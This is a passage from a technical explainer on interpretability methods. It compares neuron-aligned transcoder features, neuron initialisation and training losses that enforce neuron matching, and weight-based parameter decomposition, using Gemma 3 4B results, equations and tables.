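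The same approach could distinguish the two ways of computing Danish at layer 8. Researchers would swap in Sweden from another prompt and leave Copenhagen in the stream. If the original then predicts Swedish, a replacement that reads Copenhagen would still predict Danish, and the loss would penalize the mismatch. Unlike a Jacobian penalty, such a loss tests large changes. But each swap needs extra runs of both models, and training would cover only the swaps researchers chose to include.

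Interventions on the prompt are simpler but less specific. *MCD* (2026) trains a small vision-language model to change its prediction in the same way as a larger one when the relevant evidence is removed from the prompt. This can show that the student uses the same evidence. But removing Copenhagen from a prompt also stops the model from deriving Denmark from it, so the intervention can't distinguish a student that uses Denmark as an intermediate step from one that goes directly from Copenhagen to the answer.

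Work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components, has moved towards broader interventions. Researchers found that removing all supposedly irrelevant components at once can give the right output by accident, because the effects of the removed components cancel. They began removing random subsets during training, and later subsets that an adversary chooses to cause the most damage. Researchers could test a transcoder's features in a similar way, but the original model has no matching features to remove. Unless they also tie the features to individual neurons, they can make the same swap in both models only at parts the two share, such as the stream or a layer's output.

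## Tying features to the model's own neurons and weights

If a transcoder feature matched a single neuron, researchers could delete the feature from the replacement model and the neuron from the original, then compare the effects. Some remedies therefore tie features to the original model's neurons or weights.

### Rewarding features that track neurons

Lange and colleagues suggest a loss term that rewards features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer. They had not tested the idea and gave no formula. As an illustration, let $n_i^\ell$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, and measure correlation over a batch of tokens. One possible term is

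$$\mathcal L_{\text{track}}=\mu\sum_\ell\sum_i\Big(1-\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(a_j^\ell,\,n_i^\ell)\Big)$$

This is zero only if every neuron has a perfectly correlated feature in its own layer.

In the Boolean circuit, the unfaithful cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no active features in the second layer, so its loss for that layer's neuron is the full $\mu$. A lookup table with one feature for each of the four true inputs has a loss of $0.55\mu$, because each feature has a correlation of 0.45 with the neuron. A faithful feature has a loss of zero. A single feature must use the first layer's results to match the neuron, because no threshold on a weighted sum of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ separates the true cases from the false ones.

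However, a feature can track a neuron's activity without reproducing its output. A feature with a decoder of zero adds nothing to the standard sparsity penalty, so the CLT could learn a second-layer feature that is active exactly when the neuron is, but leave its decoder at zero and still produce the answer from the early features. A better version of the loss would also compare the feature's decoder with the neuron's output weights.

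Polysemantic neurons are a harder problem. If a neuron activates on both colours and legal terms, a feature that tracks it perfectly will also mix those meanings, and transcoders are meant to avoid such mixing.

### Features that already resemble neurons

Transcoders learn many neuron-like features without any such reward. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder closely matches an MLP neuron's input weights and its decoder closely matches the same neuron's output weights.

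In a ReLU layer, a neuron's input weights are its encoder and its output weights are its decoder. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have gated neurons, which multiply two signals:

$$n_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i,\qquad g_i=w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot x,\qquad u_i=w^{\text{up}}_i\cdot x$$

When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the activation is roughly $g_iu_i$ and its gradient is roughly $u_i\,w^{\text{gate}}_i+g_i\,w^{\text{up}}_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ have about the same magnitude, this gradient points along $w^{\text{up}}_i+w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w^{\text{up}}_i-w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, and use these directions as the encoders.

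They require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 on both sides, depending on the analysis. This is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. In most of the 13 open transcoders they examined, neuron features form a visibly separate cluster, though the best cutoff for separating it ranges from 0.6 to 0.9.

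Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 9% of one open transcoder's features but 64% of its activations. If we pick a random token where a typical neuron feature is active and another where it isn't, its neuron is more active on the first about 98% of the time. But the feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron.

Neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's Jacobian alignment at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that all the other features together reach only about 0.05, against about 0.3 for the full transcoder. In the second half of the model, similar numbers of neuron features and other features are active per token, so feature counts alone don't explain the gap.

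### Which features come back after retraining

If a feature reflects something in the original layer, one would expect training to find it again from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the second run had a feature with a similarity above 0.7 on both sides. The percentages below are calculated from their counts:

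| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

Non-neuron features differ between runs partly because their encoders keep some of their random starting direction after training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the median similarity between a non-neuron feature's encoder and its starting direction was 0.48, compared with close to zero for neuron features.

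JumpReLU transcoders are an important exception. At the same width, they had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron. Most of their active features had also moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these recurring non-neuron features, which weaken the claim that only neuron features are stable. The low Jacobian alignment of non-neuron features was also measured in JumpReLU transcoders, so those features may be poorly aligned and still recur.

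A feature that recurs across transcoders isn't necessarily faithful, because two transcoders trained on the same text could both memorise the same frequent phrase. Recurrence shows that the data and the loss reliably produce the feature, but the original layer may not compute it.

### Neuron alignment in cross-layer transcoders

In the two open CLTs discussed earlier, neuron-like features tend to write less to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of each feature's squared decoder norm that goes to later layers. Depending on the layer, this share had a correlation of between −0.59 and −0.93 with the encoder's similarity to the closest neuron. Features unlike any neuron generally had shares above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like features had shares of around 0.5.

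They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections aren't faithful to the original model. That conclusion assumes a faithful feature should resemble a neuron in the layer it reads from. A feature that writes equally to its own layer and the next seven has a share of $7/8\approx0.88$, whether it correctly describes eight layers working together or skips seven steps.

### Starting training at the neurons

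Since TopK features tend to stay near where they start, Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a better starting point called neuron initialisation. They set each feature's encoder to the direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with a random sign, and add 10% random noise. A transcoder with 262,144 features starts with about 13 near-copies, on average, of each of the layer's 20,480 signed directions, and the noise lets the copies develop differently. All decoders start at zero. Training is otherwise standard, with no extra loss term.

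The gradients suggest why the match can survive. For an active feature with encoder $e_j$ and decoder $d_j$, the squared error $\mathcal L$ has gradients

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_j}=-2a_j\,(y-\hat y),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e_j}=-2\big(d_j\cdot(y-\hat y)\big)\,x$$

With $d_j=0$, the encoder doesn't change on the first step. The decoder moves towards the layer's output when the feature is active, which includes the contribution of the neuron that the encoder copies. Training therefore favours rebuilding the neuron's output weights in the decoder.

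At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% under random initialisation. This mostly shows that training preserved the match, since nearly all the encoders in the first case started with one. The corresponding shares for decoders were 93% and 12%, which is more informative because the decoders were initialised to zero.

The result is weaker when both the encoder and decoder must meet a similarity threshold of 0.6. Only 30% of features then match a neuron, up from 8%, and nearly all the rest match only on the encoder side. Either most decoders have similarities between 0.5 and 0.6, or the two measurements come from different training settings.

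With neuron initialisation, transcoders reach the same loss sooner, and the sparser ones have fewer features that are never active. But this initialisation doesn't recover every neuron, even when the transcoder has enough features. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small networks and uses only a few of them on each token. One of its layers has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. Neuron initialisation raised the share of these neurons with a matching feature from 26% to 44%.

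### Enforcing the match during training

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested two methods that keep features close to neurons throughout training. One, the Neuron Feature Transcoder, gives each signed neuron 16 features, which can be active only when that neuron is among the most active in the layer. The transcoder keeps up to four of the 16, then selects the 32 strongest features across all neurons. It also adds a learned multiple of the neuron's direction to each feature's encoder. Because it needs to evaluate only the features of active neurons, it could in theory run up to 160 times faster than an ordinary TopK encoder, but memory access limits the speedup to about two times.

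The other method, Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss, allows a feature to combine several neurons. It starts from neuron initialisation. At each training step, it selects the four neurons whose weights best match the feature, and adds up their directions in proportion to their similarity to the feature. If $c_j^{\text{enc}}$ and $c_j^{\text{dec}}$ are the cosine similarities between the feature's weights and these sums, the extra loss term is

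$$-\lambda\sum_j\big(c_j^{\text{enc}}+c_j^{\text{dec}}\big)$$

A feature that copies one neuron can score as well as one that combines four, so the term doesn't favour combinations. In practice it seems to have pulled features towards their closest neuron and away from the next three.

The table compares the methods on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 32 active features. Neuron features here have a similarity above 0.6 on both sides.

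| Training method | Activations from neuron features | Unexplained variance (FVU) | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 9% | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation | 30% | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Neuron Feature Transcoder | 63% | 22.1% | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss | 69% | 21.3% | 1.38 | 0.232 |

Reconstruction gets modestly worse, with FVU rising by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the benefit is also modest. In the bottom row, the share of activations from neuron features rises more than sevenfold, while Jacobian alignment rises by only 0.007. These figures have no error bars, so some of the differences could be noise. Doubling the number of active features in an ordinary transcoder raised alignment to 0.276, more than any of the neuron-based methods did.

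This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that neuron features account for nearly all of a transcoder's alignment. If a transcoder were faithful because its features resemble neurons, these methods should have raised alignment much more.

The threshold allows loose matches, which may partly explain this. The alignment between two outer products is the product of their encoder and decoder similarities, so a feature with both similarities at 0.6 has an alignment of only 0.36 with its neuron's contribution, compared with 0.81 if both were 0.9. Near-copies also use up the budget of active features, so 32 active features in a Neuron Feature Transcoder might belong to only eight neurons.

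Both of the stronger methods can also cause feature splitting and absorption. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broader one. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases, so the broader feature is inactive on some inputs that fit its meaning. For example, if a neuron is active on "red" and "transparent", giving each word its own feature makes the neuron easier to understand. But if the neuron is active only on "red", its 16 features might divide up red cars, red paint and red flags, and a circuit could then fail to show that these all involve red.

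Shabalin and Piotrowski report that their ordinary transcoders don't show these problems by default. They also found that the new methods didn't improve interpretability. Different features pick out different groups of passages from a neuron's activations. A language model could tell these groups apart 92% to 93% of the time with the new methods, compared with 94% with the ordinary transcoder.

### Are neurons the right units?

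Neurons are good candidates for the parts of the computation that a replacement should match, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately and sums their contributions to produce its output.

But a feature can describe several neurons correctly without resembling any of them. Suppose ten ReLU neurons have mutually perpendicular input weights and mutually perpendicular output weights, all of length 1, and their activations are always equal. One feature could read from the sum of their input directions and write to the sum of their output directions, with the right scale. It would reproduce their joint output exactly, but its encoder and decoder would each have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ with the corresponding weights of any one neuron.

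Its Jacobian alignment with the ten neurons would also be only 0.32, because the Jacobian includes the effect of changing each neuron's input separately, even if those inputs never change separately on real text. So the Jacobian test isn't wholly independent evidence that neurons are the right units. A summary scores lower if it leaves out distinctions between neurons, whether or not the model uses those distinctions.

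Bigrams, pairs of neighbouring words such as "social security", are the clearest case of concepts that transcoders isolate and neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished the full phrase from text with only one of its words. The passage that most activated the unit contained the bigram in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0% for neurons. A classifier using eight neurons could still detect the bigrams almost perfectly, so the information is spread over several neurons.

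It is less clear that the model treats each bigram as one unit. A datapoint feature would also memorise a frequent phrase. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, but only 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder that detected bigrams equally well. Training a transcoder differently doesn't change the original model, so we can't infer what the model computes from the presence of a bigram feature alone.

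A more convincing example comes from Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red". One neuron responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and another to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". Two transcoder features respond only to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions reproduces their decoders with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. The transcoder seems to have correctly combined ambiguous neurons into a clear concept, although this is a single case.

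On 113 classification tasks covering broader concepts such as sentiment and toxicity, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the output of pruned neurons, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. Without the correction, the pruned MLPs in Gemma 3 4B had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1. Even with it, their FVU was much higher than that of the transcoders, which had no correction. The comparison would be fairer if the same kind of correction were trained on the transcoders' output.

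The evidence therefore supports neurons as a strong baseline, but it doesn't show that features are unfaithful just because they combine neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their faithfulness tests cover only Jacobians, not larger interventions. For example, researchers could test the "red" feature by changing the input along its direction and checking whether the original layer's output moves along the feature's decoder direction.

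### Components that add up to the original weights

Parameter decomposition splits the original model's weights into components, which ties the explanation to that model without assuming that neurons are the right units. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any given input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a newer version of the method to a whole language model, including its attention layers.

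They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W^\ell=\sum_c U_c^\ell\,(V_c^\ell)^\top+\Delta^\ell$$

Each subcomponent reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. Because $\Delta^\ell$ is defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out, the equation holds exactly, even for a useless decomposition. A separate loss term keeps $\Delta^\ell$ small.

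Even with no remainder, the constraint doesn't rule out memorisation. Consider a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, and two training inputs, $p=(1,0)$ and $q=(1,1)$. We can split the matrix into one component for each input and one that makes up the difference:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{for }p}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{for }q}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{never needed}}$$

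On $p$, the first component alone gives the right output, $(1,0)$, and on $q$, the second alone gives $(1,1)$. The two components add up to the original weights, and each input uses only one of them. A more natural decomposition, with one component for each coordinate, needs two components on $q$. So a penalty on the number of components in use favours memorisation, just as a transcoder's sparsity penalty can favour a datapoint feature.

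Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same kind of lookup table for a whole dataset. They exclude it by also requiring that the output stay unchanged when any combination of the components that are unimportant on an input is fully or partly removed. The memorised decomposition fails this test. If we keep the component for $q$ while processing $p$ but remove the third component, the output is $(1.5,\,0.5)$ instead of $(1,0)$. With one component per coordinate, the second contributes nothing on $p$, so removing it doesn't change the output.

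During training, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token. The random and adversarial removals described earlier are then applied to the unimportant subcomponents, and the loss penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. This protects against memorisation, which the weight-sum constraint does not prevent.

### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. With all subcomponents present but no remainder, its prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the subcomponents judged important, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

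Resistance to adversarial removal is limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Removing some combinations can therefore severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance may not be desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would almost never matter in practice. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

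The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active features in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders grew almost in proportion to their size. A language model rated the subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder features, once the team ignored those with very low importance.

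Parameter decomposition also had a lower prediction loss than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But the team had trained the decomposition on the model's final outputs and the transcoders on each layer's output. When they matched the training objectives, the decomposition was no longer clearly better overall, although its performance depended less on which objective they used for testing.

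The weight-sum constraint makes each subcomponent part of the original weights, so researchers can edit it directly in the original model, which transcoders don't allow. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, changed the model's emoticon predictions by altering what one subcomponent writes. But a part taken from the original can still play a different role when other parts are missing, as in the pruned circuits that performed nonsensical tasks. The sum also doesn't explain how subcomponents combine at the MLP's nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study those interactions, so they describe their current circuits as incomplete.
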